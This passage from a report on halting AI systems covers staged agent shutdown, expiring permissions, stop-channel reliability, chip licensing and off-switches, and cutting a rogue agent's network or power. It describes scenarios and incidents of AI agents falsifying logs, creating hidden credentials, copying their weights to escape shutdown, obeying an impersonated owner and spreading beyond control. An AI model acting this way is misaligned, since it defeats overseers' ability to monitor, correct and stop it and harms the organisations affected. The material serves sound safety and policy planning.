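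An escalator needs more than one kind of stop. Perez describes the "glide stop" that the Washington transit system used for ordinary halts, which slowed the steps gently over 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), while an emergency stop is immediate and can throw riders off balance. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, so a sudden halt can cause the explosion or toxic release that the halt was meant to prevent.

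For an AI agent, killing its program at once corresponds to category 0. Category 1 would let pending work finish or be cancelled before the program ends. Category 2 would suspend the agent so that it can take no action, but keep its program and memory loaded. This preserves evidence and allows a quick restart, but it is a poor choice if the agent may be able to lift the suspension. An immediate stop may leave a ledger entry half-finished, but it makes sense when each extra minute would do much more harm than that, for example when an agent is copying patient records to an outside server.

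The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but it does not define that state. None of the forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks in Perez's survey specifies the order of steps in a shutdown. A single definition of a safe state would be difficult because it depends on what the system does. A payment agent is safe once it can no longer send money and staff have accounted for every payment. A robot arm holding a heavy part may need to stay powered to keep its grip.

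Some services must continue even after the AI running them is halted. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restore the water immediately, because the plants need days to recover. Perez therefore proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a minimum service without the AI, such as enough capacity to triage patients or authorise payments. For physical equipment, Perez would also require a manual control that needs no password. A child alone in a kitchen could then turn off an oven that an agent had let overheat, without needing an account.

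### Shutting down an agent in the middle of a task

The purchasing agent in the earlier example needs human approval for payments above €5,000. One morning a fraudster, posing as an approved supplier, emails new bank details. At 14:00 a monitor detects that the agent is using them. By then €2,000 has reached the fraudster, and another €2,500 is with the company's bank, which will send it at 16:00. A €6,200 payment is awaiting a finance officer's approval. A helper agent is checking deliveries, and a scheduled job will email suppliers at 18:00.

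To freeze new actions, the operator sets the gate to refuse everything the agent proposes. The program can be left running because it can no longer change anything through the gate. Asking the agent or a remote service to cancel its work is less reliable. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that in MCP Tasks and A2A, two protocols for handing work to other software, cancellation depends on the receiving software's cooperation and is not guaranteed to reverse work that has already progressed.

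**Settle pending actions.** Staff ask the bank to cancel the €2,500 payment and withdraw the request for €6,200. They also make sure the ledger shows the €2,000 payment, because otherwise the agent may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory between tasks, lists such duplicate effects among the main failures of recovery. Staff should use their own credentials for this work, because they are trying to stop the agent.

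To **revoke access**, the operator cancels the agent's grant and every credential derived from it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual version in which revocation also covers sub-agents' credentials and does not depend on their cooperation. Cancelling a credential does not recall jobs that a service has already accepted, so the operator must cancel the 18:00 emails separately. If the helper also works for another manager, it can continue that work under that manager's authority.

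An operator may lose track of a sub-agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a time limit on every agent, so that orphaned ones shut down by themselves, and a cap on the number of sub-agents, to limit the damage before then. The main agent should also signal its sub-agents to stop, but it may not be able to if it has crashed.

Before ending an agent's program, staff copy its logs, prompts and working memory to storage that the agent cannot alter. A company using a hosted model does not hold the weights, so it has to record the exact version and ask the provider to keep it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a company under a stop order to preserve the weights and telemetry.

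**Confirming the stop**

Staff end the program, disable its automatic relaunch and check that the old credentials no longer work. They then compare the bank's list of payments with their own. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* counts a stop as complete only when no credential, task, trigger or message in transit can still produce an effect under the revoked authority. Under the House bill, the company confirms that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary verifies this through an audit, telemetry or an inspection. Confirmation can be the slowest step. OpenAI, for example, needed nine days to locate the last running version of its research model.

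**Conditions for restart.** Before restarting the agent, the company should find out how the false bank details got through, test the fix on the same emails, issue new credentials and remove the details from the agent's memory. Somebody outside the purchasing team should then approve a limited restart, perhaps with a person reviewing every payment for the first week. The protocol in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) also requires an accountable person to authorise recovery, but it has not been implemented. Perez found no legal instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. OpenAI's premature restart in July suggests that such a rule should require an explanation of why the agents misbehaved, as well as a repair of the flaw they used.

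This order suits an agent that has made a mistake. If the agent is stealing money, the operator should revoke its access before settling the pending payments.

### Permissions that expire

A stop command works only if it reaches the system. The alternative is to give the system permission to run that expires unless somebody renews it, which Perez describes as reversing the default. The data-center chips that Nitzberg described would work this way, stopping if they don't receive a regular message. Many process plants also work this way, with safety systems that move the process towards a safe state when they lose power or a signal.

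Suppose the purchasing agent's permission lasts an hour and the gate requests a fresh one every ten minutes. If contact is lost, the agent's access ends within an hour, even if nobody knows where the agent is running. The system can miss five renewals in a row without interruption. But if the renewal service is down for more than an hour, every agent that depends on it stops, including those doing essential work. A shorter permission stops a runaway agent sooner but makes these stoppages more likely.

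An expiring permission can also stop an agent abruptly, for example by cutting off its access to the bank halfway through a payment. The gate can prevent this by refusing new tasks during the permission's last ten minutes and using that time to settle old ones. Like revocation, expiry does not cancel work that another service has already accepted.

Renewal must depend on evidence that the agent is behaving properly, because a server that renews every permission automatically protects against lost contact but not against misbehaviour. An operator also needs a command that takes effect at once, since an hour is far too long to wait for a permission to expire when an agent is stealing data.

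A stop command must be genuine. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. Software outside the agent should therefore check who sent a command and carry it out. This also helps with agents that resist a stop, because they don't decide whether the command is valid.

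### How much a backup channel helps

An emergency stop can break without anyone noticing, since nobody normally uses it. Suppose that a stop channel develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and staff test it once a year. The failure rate λ multiplied by the test interval T is then 0.1. A fault lies undiscovered for half the interval on average, so the chance that the channel fails when needed is about

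λT / 2 = 5%.

With two channels, both must be broken at once. If their faults were independent, the chance would be about (λT)² / 3, or 0.33%. (The 3 comes from averaging the square of a risk that grows steadily between tests.) In practice some faults disable both channels together. If β is the shared fraction of faults, the chance becomes approximately

((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2.

With β at one tenth, this gives 0.27% + 0.5%, or about 0.8%. Shared faults cause roughly two thirds of the remaining risk, though they are only a tenth of all faults.

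| Arrangement | Fails when needed, yearly tests | Fails when needed, quarterly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5% | 1.3% |
| Two channels, no shared faults | 0.33% | 0.02% |
| Two channels, a tenth of faults shared | 0.77% | 0.14% |
| Three channels, a tenth of faults shared by all | 0.52% | 0.13% |

A third channel tested yearly reduces the risk much less than testing two channels every quarter, because extra channels don't protect against faults they all share. The calculation assumes that each test would reveal any fault, but a drill in which staff press the button without checking whether the bank refuses the next payment may miss a fault that lets payments continue.

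Two buttons that rely on the same login system are almost a single channel. A better pair would be the company's own gate and a block the bank can place on the account, with separate staff and passwords. Even then, the formula covers only random faults, and an attacker would look for whatever the channels have in common. If an attacker can disable both through one weakness, β is effectively 1 and the backup adds no protection. In 2017, investigators found malware called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and according to Perez, investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

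### What a halt cannot undo

Even a perfect shutdown at 14:00 would not recover the €2,000 the fraudster has already received. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state, which an operator can always roll back by deleting part of its context, from its changes to the outside world, which may be irreversible.

Some changes can, in practice, be undone by a second action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that policies specify a compensating action, such as cancelling an order, for each action with outside effects. A sent email cannot be undone this way, because a correction does not make the recipient forget the original. Compensation also becomes difficult when several agents work at once. If one agent orders laptops and another books a technician to install them, cancelling the order means finding and cancelling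 the booking too.

Few researchers have worked on this problem. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. None of them measured how well a system can reverse the effects of its tools after its authority has lapsed.

Delaying an agent's actions is more dependable than trying to reverse them afterward. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) describes a system that holds irreversible effects in a staging area and checks the whole sequence before releasing them. The paper reports fewer irreversible failures, with modest delays and requests for approval. Perez proposes legally requiring such waiting periods for certain actions, so that a bank transfer waits before settlement and a deleted file stays recoverable.

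The benefit is easy to calculate. If an agent sends r harmful emails a minute and staff freeze it t minutes after the first one, a holding period of h minutes lets out

r × (t − h)

emails, or none if h is at least t. At ten emails a minute and a freeze after 30 minutes, 300 get out with no holding period, 100 with a period of 20 minutes and none with one of 30. The same half hour would be unacceptable for a message telling a doctor that a patient's heart is failing, so the length of the delay has to depend on the action.

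## Licences and off-switches built into AI chips

An expiring permission stops an agent only while the gate that checks it is in place, and whoever runs the servers can remove the gate. If the chips themselves required the permission, it would apply to anyone who used them, including a thief or an uncooperative government.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, only while the block has an allowance left.

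### How a chip gets its licence

1. When the chip powers on, each block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
2. A controller on the chip collects the nonces, and the chip's owner sends them to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs each nonce with its private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against the matching public key, which the factory has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount.
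5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block stops, and the chip's calculations fail.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 × 10^12 licences. There are 3.4 × 10^38 possible nonces, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 10^−26. Petrie's count of licences is ten times too high, but this makes no practical difference. The chip also holds no secret worth stealing, because it checks signatures with a public key, which cannot produce them.

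The authority stops a chip by withholding its next licence. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a stop command. Withholding the licence also works on chips that are offline.

The circuits would be small. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

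### How long a licence should last

If a licence lasts seven days and the owner renews it every day, the chip will stop six to seven days after the authority decides to withhold renewal, depending on when it last received a licence. The same margin lets the chip keep running if the licensing service breaks down for less than six days. In general, with a validity period V and a renewal interval R, the chip stops between V − R and V after the decision and keeps running through any outage shorter than V − R.

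| Licence lasts | Renewed | Chip stops after | Survives outages under | Signatures a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Daily | 6–7 days | 6 days | 12,000 |
| 1 day | Hourly | 23–24 hours | 23 hours | 280,000 |
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | 50–60 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.7 million |

The last column assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, since every block needs its own signature. Shorter licences involve the same trade-off as an agent's expiring permission. Petrie favours licences that last for days, with satellite links or even hand-carried storage devices in case the connection fails. Licences that long expire too slowly for most emergencies, but they are suitable for dealing with stolen chips or a data center whose operator ignores an order to stop.

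Petrie's design counts operations instead of days, so an owner who runs the chips at half speed makes a seven-day allowance last fourteen days. Each new licence also adds to any unused allowance, so an owner who received seven days' worth every day would have about 180 days in reserve after a month. To limit this reserve, the authority could issue seven days' worth at the start and one day's worth daily after that.

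But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data center that had a power cut during a licensing outage could not restart its chips. The authority would also have to issue a full seven days' allowance after every power cut, and an owner could falsely report power cuts to build up a reserve. A maximum allowance built into each block would prevent owners from building up this reserve.

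### Finer controls than on and off

When a licence lapses, all work on the chip stops, harmful or not. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would allow narrower rules. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor, which all data and instructions pass through. This processor could require a licence only for certain work, such as very large training runs, or let a particular model run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place.

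It could also keep essential services going. If the licence lapsed, the chip would fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that always permits small clusters of chips, or models that authorities have signed as safe. A hospital's approved model would then keep running if everything else were shut down. But the approval is irrevocable, so the licence could not stop the model if it later proved dangerous. Like a token count, the guarantee processor also cannot tell a security team's search for software flaws from an attacker's, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge.

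**Metering.** A licence can permit a fixed amount of computation. A licence for 10^20 operations would let the earlier example model, with 100 billion active parameters, process at most 500 million tokens, however the customer divided the work among accounts. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms, Ansari (2026) notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, but considers them the weakest basis for metering because Nvidia designed them for debugging and because firmware can access them.

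**Limits on linking chips.** A "fixed set" rule would allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips. One proposal that Ansari discusses would limit traffic outside the group to 1 gigabyte a second. Copying the weights of that 100-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, would then take over three minutes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed sets in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent dangerous training runs. But companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The limit would restrict deployed agents even less. An agent writing 50 tokens a second sends only a few hundred bytes a second, so thousands of separate groups could run agents and coordinate them by text.

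**Location checks.** A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time t, the chip is at most

c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 km away, so it can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret identity key and answer from a computer near the landmark. According to an estimate that Ansari cites, a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

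A stricter version disables a chip that cannot prove it is in a permitted place. Whoever runs the landmarks could then shut down a chip by ignoring its requests, so Petrie and colleagues suggest making the requests anonymous and having several states run the landmarks. Even an accurate location does not reveal who is using the chip over the internet.

### Who can sign, and who can refuse

If one authority holds the signing key, it can license anyone and shut down everyone. The design can instead require signatures from several key holders. With n holders and k required signatures, a thief needs k keys to issue licences, and n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chips. For five holders:

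| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, so better protection against unauthorised licences makes a shutdown easier to cause. Requiring every signature would let any one holder, including a state with a key, stop all the chips. It would also be unreliable. If each of five holders is independently unavailable 1% of the time, a system that needs all five signatures fails 4.9% of the time, compared with about 0.001% for one that needs any three.

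In Petrie's design, a thief could use a stolen copy of the signing key only to issue licences. The thief could not disable the world's AI with it, which is what critics worry about. The theft would still be serious, because the public key is part of the circuit and the authority could not replace it in existing chips. The thief could keep those chips running for the rest of their working lives. Petrie therefore recommends separate keys for different batches of chips.

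An attacker could shut down AI chips worldwide by destroying the licensing keys or taking over the licensing service. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Backups in several countries make this less likely, but they also give thieves more places to steal keys from. Splitting control among several holders protects against both loss and theft, provided that the holders don't share software or suppliers that one attack could compromise.

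### What exists and what is still on paper

Ansari's hardware taxonomy rates each mechanism by how close it is to use.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Products or functional prototypes exist | Export controls, inspections, cutting off cloud customers |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries |
| Needs research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | Off-switches, remote disablement, tamper-resistant metering, flexHEGs |
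| Speculative | No clear route to a product | On-chip limits on linking, control of training runs by several signatories |

Ansari's table lists remote disablement a second time, as politically speculative. Ansari took the ratings from published proposals and chose the more cautious rating where they disagreed. Barnett and colleagues similarly gave hardware-enabled controls and hardware-enabled location tracking the lowest of their three grades.

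Some of the components are already on the market. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the H100 at the factory, and the chip runs only signed firmware and can produce cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, known as attestation. Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who buy them, shows that licensing chip functions can work commercially. A scheme from RAND would license AI chips in a similar way, cutting them to 1% of their performance when a licence expires.

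Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If work began at the end of 2026, metering would not be widespread until sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Chips the scheme would not control

Chips already sold have no security blocks. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, these chips would make up 16% of the total two years after all new chips started to include the blocks, and less than 3% after four. But they could still run every model they run today, and probably better ones as software improves.

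Weaker controls could arrive sooner. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the think tank CNAS (2024), suggests using firmware updates to add an early form of operating licence, linked to the terms of the export licence, to exported chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems could rely on locks, seals, cameras and a custom network card that does the guarantee processor's job for a whole server. Both approaches need the owner's cooperation or regular inspections, so they would provide little control in a hostile country.

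An owner with a laboratory could also attack the chip itself. Precise voltage changes can make a circuit skip a check, and a focused beam of ions can edit its wiring. Petrie's defence is to put many copies of the security block on each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic beside them. If an attacker needs to disable 5,000 blocks and succeeds with each one 99.9% of the time, the chance of unlocking the chip is 0.999^5000, or 0.7%, assuming the blocks fail independently. If the blocks shared a design, an attacker could use a flaw in it to defeat them all at once, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip.

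Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against such attacks. The blocks could be larger, since 10,000 of them at five times the size would occupy only about 2.5% of an H100. A flexHEG concentrates its defences in the enclosure and wipes its secrets if somebody breaks in. It can also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

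Even a state would find it impractical to edit thousands of chips one by one. Ansari is more concerned about a state planting a backdoor during design or manufacture, because the backdoor would affect an entire production run. Inspectors could look for backdoors by taking apart a sample of chips. Ansari argues that the realistic standard is for tampering to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections. Such evidence is enough to expose a treaty violation but does not stop the chips from running.

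Foreign buyers have good reason to distrust an off-switch whose keys are in Washington, because it would give a few states, led by the United States, power over infrastructure on which other countries depend. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for AI inspections, cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Published designs and shared keys would reduce buyers' distrust, as would a baseline ruleset that no government could withdraw. People accept some hardware controls, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, which CNAS (2024) praises. But it protects the device's owner by blocking unauthorised software and deterring theft, whereas a licence requirement restricts the owner to protect others.

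Countries that reject the scheme may buy or make other chips. Advanced manufacturing is concentrated in three firms, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them. In a game-theoretic model that Ansari cites, very strict export controls can speed up a rival's chip development. Off-switches could have the same effect. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEGs could govern only the most compute-intensive AI, and that any state able to make chips could leave an agreement by producing ordinary ones again.

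### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers are considering a much weaker requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether somebody has illegally diverted them. In the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, this can be either a location signal or a periodic audit at the buyer's site, and the Commerce Department decides which. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques already feasible at enactment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrived.

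The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

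In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The defence bill reported on 9 December included language from the Act (Hindustan Times, 2026, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*), but it was not yet law. The committee's version of the Act requires a way to detect diversion but no off-switch, so a smuggled chip could go on working after the authorities found out where it was. That version also does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

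## Cutting network connections and electrical power

An authority could in principle cut an AI system's electricity or network connection without the developer's help or special hardware. A chip needs electricity even if it has no off-switch, and an agent running on it needs a network connection to reach anything outside the building. In a report for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues make these cuts the last two steps in an escalating series of responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control.

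| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
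| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator refuses or doesn't answer, or the agent has got into its systems |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points, the building's operator | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack clear legal power |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

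Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. It is needed only if the earlier responses fail. The developer may refuse to act, may have lost the ability to act, or may find its own monitoring and credentials turned against it. People may also take too long to agree that the system is out of control. A capable agent could cause all of these failures, for example by deceiving the staff who would order a shutdown, so the six rungs can fail together, just as two stop buttons can if they rely on the same login system.

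### An agent in rented data-center space

Officials might override legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Colgan and colleagues base their argument on a less extreme scenario, in which a moderately capable agent runs on identifiable hardware.

In one scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model for private use and fine-tunes it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins collecting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm falsified logs, so monitoring doesn't reveal the break-ins. It also creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of credentials to revoke. The developer can't shut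 the agent down because the licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the servers.

The building's operator is then in the best position to act. It can switch off the firm's servers at a breaker inside the building, beyond the point where backup power enters, and leave the other tenants running. But the operator knows the firm only as a paying customer and may want a court order first. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

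That route may be too slow. If the agent can read its own weights, it could send them elsewhere. Sending the 200 gigabytes of weights for the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples would take minutes over a fast connection and about four and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

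It therefore makes sense to cut the network before the power. This also stops the agent from sending new commands to the organisations it has broken into, although programs it left there may keep running. But a large data center may have connections from several carriers, and missing a single one could let the agent get out.

### Finding the machines

Officials must know which building to disconnect. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could train it. The 200-gigabyte model would fit in the memory of one server with eight H100 chips. Such a server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, about as much as eight American homes use on average, and would not stand out on a utility's meters. Larger models may need several servers, but still far fewer than a training site uses.

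Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggest tracing a rogue system through its internet address, or using watermarks and AI-text detectors to recognise its output. They warn that the search could be practically impossible if many copies run on home computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. An address may also lead to the wrong place. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents launched their attack on Hugging Face from another company's customer environment.

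The problem also came up in a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to *Infinite Potential*, working out who was behind the attack was a key need in shaping the international response.

### Why data centers keep running without the grid

Data centers have batteries and generators that take over automatically when grid power fails or becomes unstable. These have worked well several times in Northern Virginia, which has an exceptional concentration of data centers. On the morning of 22 July 2026, a transmission line there failed and about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls this the largest such transfer that the regional grid operator, PJM, has experienced, and lists similar events on 10 July 2024 and 17 February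 2025. Power Magazine described the 2026 transfer as "a clean success" inside the buildings.

In that incident, the data centers' own equipment reacted to a brief disturbance, which is not quite the same as a utility cutting off their power. A fire at a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025 was closer to a utility cutoff. The data centers served by the substation ran on backup power for several days, according to a state agency cited in Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. An AI agent running in one of them would have had ample time to copy itself.

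To stop a site with backup generators, officials would have to cut grid power and also shut down the generators or block fuel deliveries. Officials who can get inside to shut down the generators can use the site's breakers instead. If the operator or a foreign government keeps them out, the site may run for several days on stored fuel after they cut the grid connection.

Some new sites don't use the grid as their main power supply. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to rely mainly on on-site power, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. When the gas turbines that were the main power source for one off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours, the site kept running on diesel generators.

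Disconnecting many large sites at once can also endanger the grid. In the July event, 2,970 megawatts of demand disconnected first, and the resulting voltage disturbance caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect, according to PJM. Utility Dive reported that total demand on PJM's system fell by about 3.8%, and the grid withstood the loss. But The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) explains that the more demand drops at once, the harder it is to reduce supply in time to prevent damage to power plants. A government that wanted to cut off a whole cluster would need the grid operator to lower generation at the same time.

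### Who may order a power cut

US emergency powers over electricity serve mainly to keep it flowing. In May 2025, for example, the Department of Energy ordered a Michigan utility not to retire a power plant of about 1,500 megawatts (Klass and Owen, *The President and the Power Grid*, 2026).

Other orders do target data centers, but they move them onto their own generators, which would leave any rogue agent inside running. In January 2026 the department authorised PJM to have data centers and factories switch to backup power during a cold snap, which would free electricity for households and hospitals (Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026)). A similar order followed on 18 May, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026). By July the department had given PJM six such authorisations since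 May, Spotlight PA (2026) reported.

Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's power quickly enough. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the rules make no provision for an industrial site that needs urgent disconnection, or for a computing facility that harms people thousands of miles away. A president could try to stretch existing emergency powers, but the utility or the data center's owner might challenge the order in court.

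New legislation would not necessarily solve this. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. Two of the five ways they expect a shutdown order could fail involve locating the agent and dealing with backup power, and a clear legal mandate would not fix either problem.

### Shutting down the internet, or the electronics

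Shutting down any one data center would do little to stop a dangerous system if copies of it had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI assumed to threaten humanity or the survival of the government. It does not cover local measures such as cutting power to data centers.

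| Option | What it would do | What it would need | How the AI might survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw internet routes | Make most networks unreachable | Control of nearly all the largest carriers, most of them probably outside the US | Build routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the domain-name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Make most lookups fail after about a day | Control of the 12 organisations that run its root servers, nine of them based in the US | Use the numerical addresses directly |
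| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Slow traffic and isolate some regions | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Use satellites and private lines |
| Detonate nuclear weapons in space | Damage electronics and power lines with an electromagnetic pulse | Possibly well over a hundred detonations | Run on shielded machines or restore backups |
| Release counter-AI software | Take computing capacity from the AI, or delete it | Strong hacking ability that stays under human control | Adapt faster than the software |

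An AI would need the domain-name system less than people do. The system looks like the easiest target, but it exists because people find names easier to remember than numbers. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest internet exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but an AI might need little capacity to coordinate its copies by text.

Shutting down the internet would be more certain to harm people than to hinder the AI. Vermeer lists financial systems, public safety, traffic control and the control systems of critical infrastructure among the functions that depend on the internet. Payments could stop, and emergency services could lose contact with one another. The shutdown would also only contain the AI. Responders would still have to organise its removal from infected machines without using the internet.

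The nuclear option has an even worse balance of harm. At its peak, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, which would reduce this to about 50 volts, and large computing facilities may be similarly well shielded. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take

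15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150

detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses could ruin power grids while leaving many servers intact, and other nuclear states might take them for the start of a war.

Counter-AI software would be more selective. One type would spread between computers and use up the capacity that the rogue system needs, while another would find and delete the rogue system's copies. Defenders could give the second type whole data centers to run on, whereas the rogue system might have to steal computing capacity. But software independent enough to defeat the rogue system might itself escape control.

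Vermeer judges that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. Counter-AI software seems more promising but is highly speculative. Vermeer therefore favours prevention and advance planning with other countries over drastic action by one country during a crisis. The study omits local measures, but this doesn't weaken its conclusion much, since those measures would need the same international coordination to have a worldwide effect.

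### Preparing for an emergency

In the appendix to MIRI's paper, Barnett and colleagues put more weight on slowing a rogue AI's spread. They suggest identity checks at the cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms that it might use to acquire resources. They also propose finding and fixing software flaws beforehand, and running publicity campaigns that urge people not to cooperate with rogue systems. Their last resorts include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic weapons and widespread cyberattacks, all of which they present as subjects for research.

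They would also build circuit breakers into stock markets, power grids and supply chains, to stop one failure from causing others. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves such automatic cutoffs for accidents, such as when many agents compete for resources faster than people can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from each other should end that kind of incident. An AI that deliberately resists would adapt, so Gruetzemacher proposes an escalating response that begins with closer monitoring and isolation. At the most extreme level, governments would shut down power and factories and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

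Losing power could disable life-support equipment, and hospitals' own generators eventually run out of fuel. Gruetzemacher argues that making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient would reduce the harm of a shutdown and make leaders more willing to order one. These are good reasons to invest in such supplies, but leaders who are more willing to order a shutdown are also more likely to order one after a false alarm.

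Nobody has settled how bad an incident must be to justify such steps. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, in another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers rehearse their escalation procedures.

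### When disconnection comes in time

Physical disconnection is most useful against a system that runs in a few known buildings and has no copies elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down data centers if the system is confined to them. The agent in the rented space fits this description until it copies itself, so the building's operator would have to act before then. An advance agreement letting the operator isolate a tenant's servers for a few hours while a judge reviews the evidence would help more than new authority over the grid.

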